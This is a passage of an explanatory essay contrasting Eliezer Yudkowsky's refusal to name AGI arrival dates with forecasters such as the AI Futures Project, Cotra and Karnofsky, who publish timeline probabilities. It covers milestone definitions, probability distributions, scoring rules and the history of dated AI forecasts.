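# Refusing to State AGI Dates versus Publishing Timeline Probabilities

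## What it means to give or withhold an AGI date

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to say when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive work, would arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, published that year, he called naming particular years "cognitively harmful". The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes the dates by which its members give AGI a 50% chance of arriving, and revises them every few months.

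In this field, a *timeline* is a view of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. Yudkowsky and the AI Futures Project both expect AGI to come, fear that it will go catastrophically wrong, and describe its timing as very uncertain. They disagree about whether to put that uncertainty into numbers and share them.

### What a timeline forecast contains

A timeline forecast dates a particular milestone, and the term AGI alone does not specify which one. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several milestones people have in mind when they talk about timelines: the first system with some set of abilities, the first effect of a given size on the physical world, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone. These events could be years apart.

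Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI forecasts in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, gave a precise definition of "high-level machine intelligence". It is a machine that can do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list at least as well as the median paid worker, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Changing any of those figures changes the date. Someone who cares mainly about jobs might ask instead about 70% of occupations at human cost. Muehlhauser found that published forecasts rarely came close to this precision, so two people who name the same year may be predicting different events.

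The AI Futures Project dates several milestones separately. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "Superhuman AI Researcher" for roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than keep the best human researchers in the world without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, which is what the group means by AGI, beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Since August 2026, the group's forecasts have been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a government ban that delayed AGI by ten years would not count against them.

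The second ingredient is a distribution, which spreads probability over the possible arrival dates. A hypothetical forecaster at the end of 2026 believes the following.

| AGI arrives in | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 14% | 42% |
| 2030 | 10% | 52% |
| 2031–2040 | 30% (3% a year) | 82% |
| after 2040, or never | 18% | 100% |

Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2028. Her median, the date by which she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, falls late in 2030, because her cumulative probability rises from 42% to 52% during that year. If a journalist asks for the most likely year, she can truthfully answer 2028, even though she thinks there is a 72% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of that year.

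The gap comes from the shape of the distribution. AGI cannot arrive before tomorrow but it can be decades late, so the probabilities are concentrated in the early years and trail off over the later ones. A scenario built step by step can give an even earlier date. Suppose AGI requires two independent, consecutive stages, each with a 40% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking three. A scenario that uses the most likely length for each stage finishes in two years. But the most likely total is four years, at 33%, and the chance of finishing in two is only 16%. In the comment thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a reader raised this concern about the mode in *AI 2027*, and one of its authors answered that he meant simply the year they thought most likely.

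*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, when most of its contributors considered 2027 or 2028 the most likely year for AGI. Their medians were later and further apart. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, gives April 2025 medians of 2028 for lead author Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for co-author Eli Lifland.

Some published medians come straight from a formal model, while others include the forecaster's own judgement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead call the adjusted figure an all-things-considered forecast. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would keep it and give up its human software engineers. Brendan Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of this by January 2030. He thought this too confident, and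 his all-things-considered figure was 60%.

### From a single year to silence

Forecasters who agree on a milestone still differ in how much they disclose about its timing. The most explicit option is to name one year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had defined the milestone better and added predictions for the years in between. A single year also leaves out how sure the forecaster is. A full distribution, like the curves the AI Futures Project posts for each of its members, includes this and so is more informative, even though it commits the forecaster to less.

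A common compromise is to give a few points on a probability distribution. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021) gave "transformative AI" more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. A range is less specific, such as the 70% interval of 10 to 120 years that Muehlhauser gave in 2016. Some statements give a specific time frame but only a vague probability. In autumn 2026 Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said that there was "a reasonable chance" of being in a world where, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

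A forecaster can also give a direction without a date. In his essay, Yudkowsky tells an imagined Open Philanthropy that its distributions "happen to be too long", meaning that AGI will come sooner than it thinks. A forecaster can also say "I don't know", which Yudkowsky now believes people should have said in response to the dated forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s. Finally, a forecaster can say nothing, though not necessarily as a policy. Kokotajlo began thinking about AGI around 2013, and he and Lifland can find no number of his from before 2018.

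Moving down this scale makes a statement safer but less useful. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that he saw value in detailed hypotheses even when any particular one is unlikely.

### What a refusal can mean

Someone who declines to name a year may have no number in mind, may have one but keep it private, or may believe that nobody's number deserves weight. These positions are easy to confuse, partly because Yudkowsky, the best-known person to refuse, takes some version of all three within a few pages.

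He says he has not tried to force himself to name a median year. He concedes that this is a weak defence, because he must still have an implicit distribution, meaning the probabilities that a person's plans and actions reveal whether or not anyone states them. Kokotajlo gave an example in February 2024, when he remarked that he expected to need some money within three years because he put the chance of AGI by then at 50%. If he had arranged his savings that way without saying why, an observer could have guessed much the same belief.

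Later in the essay, Yudkowsky mentions his "unspoken median", worries that voicing his feelings about timing might do harm, and admits that his behaviour points to a median well before 2050. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) that Yudkowsky offers few numbers but did once give the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously".

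The most ambitious claim is that the numbers deserve no weight, and Yudkowsky makes it about methods that infer a date for AGI from facts about the brain or evolution. He wants people to discard such models entirely, so that the results cannot influence them, and to plan on at most two years of warning. He allows that a researcher with an unpublished technical insight might predict the timing better, and he warns people against assuming that nobody else can know what they themselves don't.

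A person who refuses to give an AGI date may have no estimate, may be keeping one private, or may believe that no estimate deserves weight. If they have none, a few questions or a bet might produce one. If they are keeping it private, the dispute is about the downsides of disclosure, and the estimate itself may be good. Only the claim that no estimate deserves weight depends on how well people forecast this sort of event, which has to be judged from past forecasts.

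### Checking a forecast against events

To check a forecast, people must first agree on resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Muehlhauser's definition comes close to supplying them, since a panel could in principle test a machine on each occupation in the list. The panel would disagree about whether Karnofsky's transformative AI had arrived, because he describes it as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future".

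Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts, but AGI will arrive for the first time only once. Readers can therefore judge an AGI forecaster's calibration only from forecasts on other questions, and have to decide how far that skill carries over to AGI.

A single outcome can still earn a log score. This is a penalty, in bits, equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If AGI arrived in 2028, the invented forecaster above, who gave that year 18%, would pay

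−log₂(0.18) ≈ 2.5 bits.

If AGI arrived in 2028, a rival who had given that year a 50% chance would receive a penalty of one bit, and one who had given it 2% would receive about 5.6. Anyone who had ruled the year out would receive an infinite penalty. Bold forecasters therefore do well when they are right and very badly when they are wrong, while those who spread their probability over many years are penalized somewhat whatever happens.

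### Dated forecasts since 1988

This account of modern dated forecasts begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated from the workings of the retina that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second. He then extrapolated the growth of computing power and concluded that strong AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would match the brain. Supercomputers did reach that speed by then, but strong AI did not arrive. Moravec had a trend to support his forecast of computing power, but not his assumption about how much computing power intelligence needs.

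In a 1993 speech, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He knew this might sound like a familiar joke, since Charles Platt had already observed that forecasts of strong AI always put it thirty years away. Yudkowsky, who later refused to give a date, wrote in 1999, at nineteen, that the most realistic estimate for an AI that could improve itself past human level was 2020, a year that passed without one.

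Surveys combine the forecasts of many experts instead of relying on one. In the earliest survey Muehlhauser reviewed, published by Donald Michie in 1973, almost all the British and American computer scientists expected human-level computing to be more than twenty years away. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2014 survey, which Muehlhauser considered the best, went to the hundred most-cited living AI scientists. The median answers were 2024 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Muehlhauser suspected that people with no real idea say 10 to 50 years, because they see no path to anything sooner and think anything later sounds overconfident. He estimated by eye that the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar year.

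Open Philanthropy then funded much more elaborate work. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the computation needed to train a brain-sized AI model and when somebody could afford it, gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky wrote his essay in reply and noted that the report's median was about thirty years away. Another of the reports, based on little more than how long people had been trying and how much they had invested, gave 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky combined these findings in his 2021 figures. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judged that Cotra had been right about much of the course of AI but that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. He put the plausible range at the late 2020s to the 2040s.

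The AI Futures Project's record belongs to this last period. By its own reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November, 2027 at the end of 2022, 2028 in February 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. The early entries are uncertain, since the 2018 figure is a guess based on the 30% chance by 2040 he gave on a forecasting site, and the November 2020 figure referred to a "point of no return". Even so, the series shows his median moving both earlier and later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid 2028. In November 2026, after the research group METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and put the chance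 of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Mowshowitz, looking at the same evidence, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

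## The case for naming no year

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is a series of imaginary conversations in which he argues with Moravec in 1988, Open Philanthropy in 2020, and an invented heckler named Humbali, who responds to every confident statement by asking "what if you're wrong?" The piece is long and digressive, but its argument has only a few steps. Yudkowsky makes the same argument to Moravec and Open Philanthropy because he thinks they made the same mistake thirty-two years apart.

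### Two lines that cross

Yudkowsky argues that AGI will arrive when developers have as much computing power as they need to build it. Their computing power grows every year, while the amount they need falls because researchers keep learning how to get more intelligence out of the same hardware. He concludes that the two will eventually meet, so he can be sure that AGI is coming while claiming not to know when.

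Dating the crossing takes more. Let H(t) be the hardware available in year t, K(t) what people know by then about building intelligence, and R(K) the hardware that someone with that knowledge would need. AGI arrives in the first year T for which

H(T) ≥ R(K(T)).

Moravec had a good graph of H, but nobody has one of K, and Yudkowsky thinks the obvious substitutes, such as counting scientific papers, are silly. He writes that "we know almost nothing" about R.

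A hypothetical example shows how much the missing curves matter. Suppose affordable computing power grows a thousandfold every ten years, or 0.3 powers of ten a year. If the best current method needs a thousand times more computing power than anyone can afford, and better methods lower the requirement by another 0.3 powers of ten a year, the gap closes in five years. If the method needs a trillion times more, and better methods lower the requirement by only 0.1 powers of ten a year, the gap closes in thirty. The hardware graph is the same in both cases, so it can't show which is more likely.

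Moravec used the human brain to estimate R. Yudkowsky replies that the brain shows, at most, what evolution needed, and that evolution's methods were nothing like an engineer's. He compares Moravec's approach to searching for lost keys under the streetlight because the light is better there.

Some commenters on the essay thought he had given too little weight to the one curve that forecasters do have. Carl Shulman pointed out that the computing power used in AI had grown by many powers of ten, while human labour had grown by only a few. He argued that hardware explains more of past progress than labour does on plausible breakdowns, so forecasters should give hardware the most weight. Vanessa Kosoy answered that holding labour constant is not the same as holding algorithms constant. She asked whether the search methods of old chess programs could match AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's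 best Go players, with any sensible amount of extra computing power.

Another commenter gave measurements for chess. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 world computer championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. With modern hardware, it could have won on less than a thousandth. Hardware therefore looks much more important for matching the 1995 champion, but software looks much more important for matching a program from 2015, because nobody can scale the old programs up that far. AGI resembles the 2015 goal, since no existing method has reached it, and this favours Yudkowsky. Shulman's point still holds in a modest form, because a forecaster who knows one of the three curves is better informed than one who knows none.

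### Why a wider range does not rescue a bad estimate

The natural response is to keep the estimate and widen the range around it, as Moravec does in the dialogue. He offers 2000 to 2020 instead of 2010, because if his figure for the brain is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date moves by only ten years. Yudkowsky still refuses, saying that a range that wide might include the right year by luck, but that the calculation behind it measures the wrong thing.

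He explains this with a joke law of his own, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Suppose somebody calculates that destroying the world now takes an IQ of 200, and the smartest person alive has an IQ of 190. Under the law, that person could destroy the world in fifteen years. Even if the law were true, the figure of 200 would be garbage, so the fifteen-year forecast would be too. Estimating the required IQ in five different ways and combining the answers into a probability distribution would make the work look more careful without making it any better.

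Yudkowsky's other example is energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would infer that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and neurons obviously use energy differently. He says that they use computation just as differently, and that people find comparing their computation more reasonable only because they know less about how each uses it.

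Open Philanthropy's report did allow for better methods, by assuming that the computing needed for a given task halves every two to three years. By Yudkowsky's reckoning, this implies that the techniques of 2006, given about fifty times as much computing, could match anything that AI did in 2021. He didn't believe it, because in those days there was no standard way to turn more computing into better results. The winning entry of 2007 in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models, since training one much larger model would not have helped. A smooth halving curve leaves out the moment when somebody finds a method that can make use of more computing.

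Karnofsky defended the report in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, writing that most of the critique attacks assumptions the report explicitly avoids, including assumptions about how its computing estimates feed into a final view of the date. He agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that people had found in its method, but *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* explains why he still used it to bound the date. If a known but wasteful method would produce transformative AI by some date, a cleverer method that nobody has thought of yet can only bring that date forward.

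Yudkowsky had anticipated this and answered that the wasteful method might not work at all. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stall not far beyond GPT-3, in which case the calculation gives no bound. But his own Open Philanthropy character objects that he can call the report's date too late only if the wasteful method works, because the report then gives a latest plausible date. If the method doesn't work, the calculation has nothing to do with when AGI arrives, and he can't say which side it errs on. Yudkowsky admits that there is "some justice" in this and splits his complaint in two. The method gives very little information about timing, and, separately, his own view of AI leads him to expect AGI sooner than the report does. Only the first complaint is an argument against dates, since the second is a judgement about timing, which he publishes no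 calculation to support.

### Foreseeing an event and dating it

Yudkowsky thinks some facts about the future are predictable, but that the date of an invention rarely is. An expert could have worried that a global pandemic would come eventually, or even that a laboratory accident would start it. But Yudkowsky says nobody could have forecast, even in October 2019, that it would start in November 2019.

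The timing of inventions has also been hard to predict. People foresaw nuclear weapons and heavier-than-air flight, but not that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903. Two years beforehand, some people still thought they were fifty years away, while others had said decades too early that they were about to happen. Yudkowsky concludes from such cases that people should plan for at most two years of warning, and less if they aren't watching the signs closely and taking them seriously. The two-year figure rests only on a few famous inventions, which people remember partly because the experts looked foolish.

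He expects that if people are still around in 2040, somebody will show that AI developed exactly on trend, though nobody in 2021 could have said which trend. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who later spent two years at OpenAI, did not foresee the AI boom. In *On being wrong about AI*, he writes that even looking back, he knows of no principle by which he should have predicted it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil did predict much of it, but he also dated the Singularity, a point of runaway technological change, to around 2045. Aaronson found that date so absurdly precise that he doubted Kurzweil had a sound method.

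### The median he keeps to himself

Yudkowsky gives separate, personal reasons for not voicing a rough guess. He has avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because he fears the spoken numbers "will be stupider than my intuitions" if he then relies on them. The worry is psychologically plausible. Someone with a complicated feel for a subject who says "40% by 2035" because somebody asked may afterwards reason from the 40% and forget the rest.

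But he offers only his own impression as evidence, and others have the opposite one. A reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that without statements of the form "I expect X by Y", it is virtually impossible to update one's beliefs and impossible to judge anyone's accuracy. The reader quoted *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book on skilled forecasters, which calls a forecast without a time frame absurd. Both sides could be right, since a number might be a poor guide for the person who made it up and still be the only thing others can check.

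The other reason is that timelines have been bad for his mental health, and he worries that they would be worse for people with "weaker immune systems" than his own. This is a reason to be careful about publishing any frightening date, even a well-estimated one. But withholding a date is an odd way to protect readers when the same essay tells them to expect two years of warning or none.

He concedes that his behaviour implies a median well before 2050. When Humbali accuses him of infinite self-confidence, he answers that he has a range of uncertainty on both sides of this unspoken median. He adds that he tries to push his estimate somewhat later, because events have tended to come more slowly than he guessed. Forecasters who publish their numbers make the same correction, but their readers can see them make it.

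### What a date should come with

Yudkowsky allows that someone else might know enough to predict when AGI will arrive. His test is whether that person can also make bold predictions about the next few years. He reasons that a model accurate enough to produce a year for AGI would also predict some of what happens before then.

His Open Philanthropy character objects that its distribution is wide, so its median doesn't claim precise timing and needs no such support. It also asks why Yudkowsky's own implicit median doesn't oblige him to make near-term predictions too. He replies that a wise forecaster admits that such probabilities are intuitive and doesn't expect them to be very good. So the demand applies to people who present a year as the result of a calculation, not to those who call it a gut feeling. On this reading, Yudkowsky could give his own median without breaking his own rules.

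Cotra's report has since faced a similar test. In a retrospective (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026), Alexander rejected its date in the 2050s but credited it with predicting the current AI boom and getting the scaling hypothesis right, the idea that much larger models would be much more capable. A model can therefore do well on the near-term predictions that Yudkowsky asks for and still get the date of AGI wrong. Good near-term predictions are some evidence for a date, but less than he suggests.

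### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky carried this view into *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In the introduction, they distinguish things that people can predict with enough knowledge and effort from "impossibly hard calls", and say that competent futurism depends on knowing the difference. One fairly easy kind of call starts from noticing that the laws of physics allow something, while dates, names and the order of events are very difficult to predict.

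Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* highlights a passage from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on how an outcome can be easy to predict when its details are not. Nobody knows which numbers a lottery player will choose or which will come up, and this uncertainty supports a strong prediction that the player will lose. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it goes into hot water, but the cube will melt. The book argues that superhuman AI is similar. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's easy prediction is that, by default, people who build superhuman AI lose control of it.

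Many people dispute that this call is easy. Even if it is, the ice cube is a poor example of an outcome that can be predicted without a date, because someone who knows the size of the cube and the temperature of the water can say roughly how long it will take to melt. Someone who doesn't know the temperature can still give a vaguer estimate, that it is unlikely to take seconds or a week. Neither estimate requires knowing about the molecules.

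The page about timing on the book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, the first person to foresee nuclear chain reactions. In 1939 he wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons. He could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years, though this would have been very valuable to know. The page then discusses powered flight, which Wilbur Wright once gloomily predicted would take a thousand years. Two years later, the *New York Times* predicted it would take a million years or more, and the Wright brothers flew two months and eight days after that.

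Yudkowsky and Soares also cite modern forecasters. In 2021, the community on Metaculus, a forecasting website, forecast that the first "truly general AI" would arrive in 2049. Its forecast moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters, people who consistently win forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

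These are real failures, and a reader should trust the next such number less because of them, but they don't show that dates are unknowable. Forecasters should revise their estimates when they learn something, and a single large revision may be sensible. However, both revisions in the Metaculus series went the same way. If that pattern is predictable, it is a bias that people can correct for. The superforecasters' 2.3% estimate for the Olympiad was also a bad forecast, and people can see that now because the superforecasters stated a number.

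Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who need to know "what day of the week it's coming on" before they act will never act, so humanity should react soon while uncertain. That is a very high standard for timing, since no published forecaster claims to know the day, and a probability distribution is a way of admitting this. They also express views about timing without giving numbers, such as a "strong chance" that nobody will know the date until it is too late for governments to respond. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* argues that self-improvement makes very aggressive timelines harder to rule out. Someone who can't rule out two years, and thinks others are foolish to do so, has given an early arrival more than a negligible probability.

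### Inventions that nobody timed

Ben Landau-Taylor bases his refusal to name a year on history, not on a theory of intelligence or computing. He summarizes *Against AGI Timelines* as arguing that the history of technology shows "you can't time things like this." He cites failed predictions about AI and the engineers who speculated about spaceflight before anyone had achieved it. Some of their designs resemble craft that later flew, but they produced many others that nobody has built. In hindsight, people see the successes and forget that the unbuilt designs looked just as promising at the time. He is also suspicious of people who think AGI is close because they can't think of any obstacles.

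Some critics thought the spaceflight example proved less than this. One replied that the unbuilt machines would have cost a superpower's entire economic output and brought no return, as people knew at the time. Another suggested that there may be several workable ways to build a rocket or an AGI, in which case discarded designs are little evidence of when the first success will come. The same reader thought the essay had the wrong title, since it made a solid case against certainty but none against trying to estimate.

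People have timed some developments well, such as the speed of supercomputers, where Moravec had decades of regular measurements to extend. History shows that it is hard to date the first appearance of something unless someone has a measured trend leading up to it and knows where on the trend it will appear. How well Landau-Taylor's argument applies to AGI therefore depends on whether present measurements of AI are such a trend. If they are, his historical cases are a poor guide. If they aren't, the cases support a good deal of doubt about every date, including the distant ones. A critic who otherwise sympathised with his essay noted that it treats the arguments for long timelines as just as sketchy as the arguments for short ones.

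### Probabilities without a method

Other sceptics start by asking why anyone should believe a forecaster's probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) say that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that all three fail for the chance that AI causes human extinction. They are writing about extinction, not about when AGI will arrive.

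No set of past events resembles extinction by AI, so forecasters can't reason from similar cases as a car insurer does with the accidents of similar drivers. Nobody has a theory of technology and government like the one that lets astronomers use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen. Forecasters can therefore offer only personal judgements. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Experts at the high end differed from superforecasters at the low end by a factor of at least 100, although the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

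A good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, and so greatly overstates the chance of one-in-a-million events. With the log score, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better, because the two differ only on rare events and random variation in the scores hides that difference.

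The objection to theory applies almost entirely to arrival dates, because Narayanan and Kapoor use the same example as Yudkowsky. They complain that forecasts of AGI assume it will need about as much computation as the brain, and then assume a figure for the brain. The objection about past events applies in part. Nobody has built AGI before, but people have built many other technologies, and AI passes new milestones every year. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of such milestones are more achievable, and that success in forecasting some is evidence of skill in forecasting others.

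The argument about rare events hardly applies here. Forecasters who publish dates typically give AGI a 10% or 50% chance by a certain year, and errors in that range show up after relatively few forecasts. If independent events each have a 20% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 20% while another says 40%, about fifty events are enough to give the first forecaster a 95% chance of having the better log score. But AGI is only one event, so the fifty would have to be questions about other things, and readers would have to believe that skill at forecasting those transfers to AGI.

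AGI is also hard to define, so precise forecasting questions about it tend to cover something narrower. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the forecast but thought it nearly worthless for policy, because the question defined parity by scores on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

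Their conclusion is also milder than a rule against stating dates. They object to governments using unexplained numbers to justify restricting people's freedom, because citizens can reasonably ask for reasons and a forecaster's hunch isn't one. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts they find helpful. They say they aren't asking forecasters to stop publishing, but they want them to explain how they reached their numbers.

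### No number, or a wide one?

Yudkowsky, Soares and Landau-Taylor all argue that it is hard to predict when AGI will arrive. Declining to state any probability goes further than that, and Yudkowsky does not always go that far. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he tells people to look for a model that makes narrow predictions and, if they can't find one, to put a numerical distribution on their uncertainty. He adds that the distribution describes their own ignorance, so someone who knows more can be more confident. He is advising them to hold a wide distribution, and does not address whether they should keep it private.

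His own example of the pandemic supports the same conclusion. In 2019, nobody could have predicted that a pandemic would start in November, but anyone could have counted the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 and estimated a chance of about 4% a year. That estimate would have been useful to a hospital deciding how many masks to store. An estimate for AGI has to come from judgement because there are no past cases to count, which makes it less reliable, but it is still the same kind of estimate.

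Discarding a bad model doesn't leave a forecaster with nothing, either. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined calculations that give tiny probabilities to disasters, such as the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider. They noted that an expert's figure is really the probability of the event if the expert's argument is sound, and the argument may not be. Write E for the event and A for the argument being sound. Then

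P(E) = P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an elaborate model puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 10%. A reader gives the model 30% weight and would otherwise have guessed 40%, so her estimate is 0.10 × 0.3 + 0.40 × 0.7 = 31%. If she follows Yudkowsky's advice and discards the model, her estimate returns to 40%. He is right that a bad model should not influence her, but she still has an estimate without it.

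Yudkowsky does have a strong reply to anyone who thinks a wide distribution is the modest, neutral choice. Humbali, who holds this view, says that if Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should spread out his probabilities until they look more like Open Philanthropy's. Yudkowsky asks him about a forecaster whose median is 50,000 years away, on the grounds that our species has taken about 50,000 years to get this far. That distribution is very wide, but it implies about a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident.

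The effect also appears at ordinary scales. The figures below assume that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already, which is one of the simplest ways to express ignorance.

| Median wait | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 24% | 75% |
| 10 years | 13% | 50% |
| 30 years | 4.5% | 21% |
| 100 years | 1.4% | 7% |

Each row spreads its probability over more years than the one above and has a higher probability that AGI won't arrive in the next decade, rising from 25% in the first row to 93% in the last. So saying "I'm very uncertain" doesn't identify which row someone believes. A critic of *Against AGI Timelines* made the same point against people who call short timelines overconfident, saying that there is no default distribution for short timelines to depart from.

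This is a good reason to distrust anyone who presents a wide distribution as what humility requires. It is a weaker reason for silence, because a person who declines to pick a row still has to act as if some row were true. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how the public should weigh warnings of catastrophe, argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities. The paper is about risk, but the point also applies to dates. "Hard to time" supports giving a number, held loosely and explained as judgement. To justify withholding the number, Yudkowsky needs his other reasons, which are that saying it would make his own thinking worse or would harm the people who hear it.

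Yudkowsky's argument about the difficulty of predicting AGI also weakens as AGI gets closer. He expects people's probabilities to start narrowing once they are close enough to guess correctly how somebody will build it, though he warns that they may fail even then. Alexander said on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast that by 2026 the dates under discussion ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s. If the early end of that range is right, the world has entered, or will soon enter, the two years in which Yudkowsky allows that some people might see AGI coming. He would need an opinion about how far away AGI is to say that those years are still far off and that predicting the timing is as hopeless as it was in 2021.

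## The case for publishing probabilities

Yudkowsky concedes that he has an implicit distribution whether or not he states it. Forecasters who publish theirs agree, and argue that if everyone who plans for the future already acts on some set of odds, it is better to write the odds down so that other people can find the mistakes. Karnofsky, Cotra and the AI Futures Project have all published their odds.

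### Plans contain odds

Consider a researcher choosing between two projects. One takes five years and would do ten units of good, but only if AGI hasn't arrived before she finishes. The other takes a few months and would do four units of good either way. If p is her probability that AGI is more than five years away, the long project is the better bet when

10 × p > 4,

which means when p is above 40%. She may sincerely believe that she has no timeline, but if she picks the long project and her choice makes sense, she is acting as if p were at least that high.

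A researcher's choice of project shows only roughly how soon she expects AGI. Someone who thinks AGI has a 45% chance of arriving by a given date might choose the same project as someone who thinks it has a 95% chance. The choice also depends on her guesses about how much good each project would do, so a colleague who disagrees with those guesses may misread her view of AGI. If she instead says 70% and her colleague says 20%, they know that they disagree about timing and can argue about that. When Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, Redwood Research defined the prediction more precisely and then gave it about a 6% chance of coming true, so anyone could see how far apart the two were.

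Lifland gave a similar reason for writing *AI 2027*. He told AXRP that a concrete scenario gives other people a place to start, because they can point to the parts they don't believe, and readers who agree with it can use it to set priorities. He and his coauthors tried for a while to write a good ending that would hold up even if a slowdown of two or three months was too short to make AI safe, but they couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. Yudkowsky fears that turning his intuitions into numbers would make them worse. Here, being specific exposed a difficulty that a vaguer account could have hidden, although *AI 2027* is a story and not a probability estimate.

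### Doubt has no safe side

A person who refuses to estimate when AGI will arrive still makes plans that depend on the date. If she keeps paying into a pension and training for a forty-year career, she is acting as if AGI is far off, with a median wait near the bottom of the earlier table.

Alexander named the reasoning behind this the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in 2023, while arguing with the economist Tyler Cowen. It goes from "nobody can be sure what will happen" to "so things will probably be fine". In his 2026 retrospective, published on Astral Codex Ten, he accused many critics of Cotra's report of making this mistake by concluding from the flaws in her model that they could go on expecting a normal future. But a flawed model can be wrong in either direction, and Alexander thinks her date was about twenty years too late. Readers who discard the forecast fall back on their earlier beliefs,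 which also need to be justified.

The fallacy doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, who gives no dates and expects the worst. Expecting AGI soon because nobody can rule it out is the opposite mistake. Alexander recommends treating forecasts as small updates that reduce near-total uncertainty to partial uncertainty.

Karnofsky thinks sceptics are entitled to some benefit of the doubt. In his essay on bounding timelines, he writes that he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most topics he would translate that into a probability of 60–65%, but here he says 50% because he thinks people who predict something so dramatic bear a burden of proof. Since he has told readers how much he took off, those who disagree can add the 10 to 15 points back, which they can't do when a sceptic makes the same adjustment in private.

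### How Cotra built the 2020 forecast

Cotra called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) a work in progress and published it partly to gather feedback. TAI stands for transformative AI.

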